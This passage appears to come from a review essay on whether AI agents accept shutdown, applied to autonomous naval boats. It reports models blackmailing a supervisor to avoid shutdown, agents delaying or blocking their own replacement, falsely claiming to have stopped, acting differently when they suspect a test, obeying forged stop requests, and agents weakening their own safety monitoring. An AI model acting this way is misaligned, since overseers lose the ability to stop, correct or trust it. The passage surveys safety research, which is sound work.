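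Three other models showed less of a trade-off than those two. All the planted requests used the wording about a human overseer. When a genuine unsigned request used the same wording, DeepSeek and Kimi always obeyed it, and Fable 5 obeyed it 96% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi each fell for only 5 of the 32 planted copies, and Fable 5 fell for one. These models can apparently tell a message addressed to them from one that merely appears in a file. That ability wouldn't protect them from an enemy who had broken into the operator's usual channel.

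Signed shutdown requests should protect AI models from forged ones, but only if the signatures are checked. The models could stop without checking the signature. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol checked 7% of signed requests but obeyed nearly all of them. An enemy could probably have stopped it by sending a request with an invalid signature or none at all. Biyani and colleagues didn't test this, because every signature in the main experiment was valid. The result favours using a separate device to check every signature before an order reaches the agent.

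### When nobody gives a direct order

Testing how an agent responds to a shutdown request measures only part of its corrigibility, because the agent might also act earlier to prevent the request from being sent. In a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

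Lynch and colleagues found that most models they tested still resorted to blackmail without an explicit goal and with a replacement that shared their aims. This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

The blackmail scenario is also now famous, which makes it less useful as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated it along with a scenario about corporate espionage. The models clearly refused to leak the files, but many of their responses to the blackmail scenario ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper recommends harder, less public scenarios.

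*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The study checked the agents' actions as well as their words. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of 6,944 conversations, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

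Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the models that almost always obeyed a signed stop request. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap in results is that the requests in *ShutdownMod* were orders, while the people in *SurvAIval* left the decision to the agent and then stopped communicating. A boat that obeys every order it receives could therefore still decide poorly when to halt once jamming has cut off its communications.

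Some of the behavior that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation was fairly mild. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many commanders would welcome. More seriously, in 35% of the conversations with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. An officer who relied on a boat's radio acknowledgement could believe the boat had halted while it was still under way.

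The agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. In the scenarios designed to isolate causes, self-preservation blocked the change in 24% of conversations when the agent faced deletion and 12% when it faced restriction instead. Concern for others could increase resistance. When a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation 10% of the time, but this rose to 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. The people in a harbour town depend on the boats in much the same way, so a boat might resist a halt out of concern for them, a motive its designers would otherwise admire.

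The design of the stop also mattered. When the agent had to carry out the change itself, it blocked the change in 82% of the cases of self-preservation. When the change would happen unless the agent intervened, it blocked the change in fewer than half of such cases. This supports a switch that cuts the power without the agent's help, as long as someone watches for interference with the switch.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 conversations, many of which put the model under growing pressure. Of six categories of behaviour, models scored highest on accepting human oversight, averaging 4.24 out of 5. Models that did well on one behaviour, such as honesty, usually did well on the others, but scores on self-preservation were almost unrelated to the rest. A navy therefore can't assume that a generally honest and careful model will also accept being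 turned off. The evidence that self-preservation is an exception is thin, since it comes from one behaviour measured in 24 models.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that thinks the situation is real. In some runs of Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, so the difference may have other causes. But it suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

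Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message in the maths test was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when the researchers had warned it in advance. In the discussion below its article, DeepMind compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably conclude that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

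In other cases, knowing about the evaluation seems to make little difference. When Zhang and colleagues told agents they were being evaluated, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise. Two other AI models read the transcripts and rated how likely each was to be a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts averaged at least 0.95. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the two models gave a set of real conversations. The low failure rate on SWE-chat is therefore less likely to be due to the tested models behaving better because they recognised a test, though the ratings can't establish whether they did.

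### From software tasks to a war

These experiments mostly interrupted office or programming work. The planted requests imitated a crude forger who used one fixed sentence and didn't adapt when it failed. No one was under fire, and a false stop left a program unfinished rather than a harbour open to attack. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of dangerous AI behaviour and could not confidently extend the results of any of them to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Problems with oversight do occur outside shutdown tests. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

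Results conflict on the fifth premise, which also concerns capability. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. In Palisade's maths test, the three most capable models resisted most. But when Biyani and colleagues gave 19 newer models an instruction to stop, without a signature, the small Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78% of tasks, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol never failed. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the larger Claude Opus 5 in none. In *SurvAIval*, too, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 one of the highest.

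There is little evidence that resistance to shutdown rises steadily as models improve. This doesn't refute the instrumental argument, which predicts only an incentive to resist. Developers train their models to accept oversight, and this training can outweigh that incentive. The best-funded developers may also do it better. The experiments can't show whether the training would hold in a much more capable system that has been at sea for a month and has learned that half its stop orders come from the enemy.
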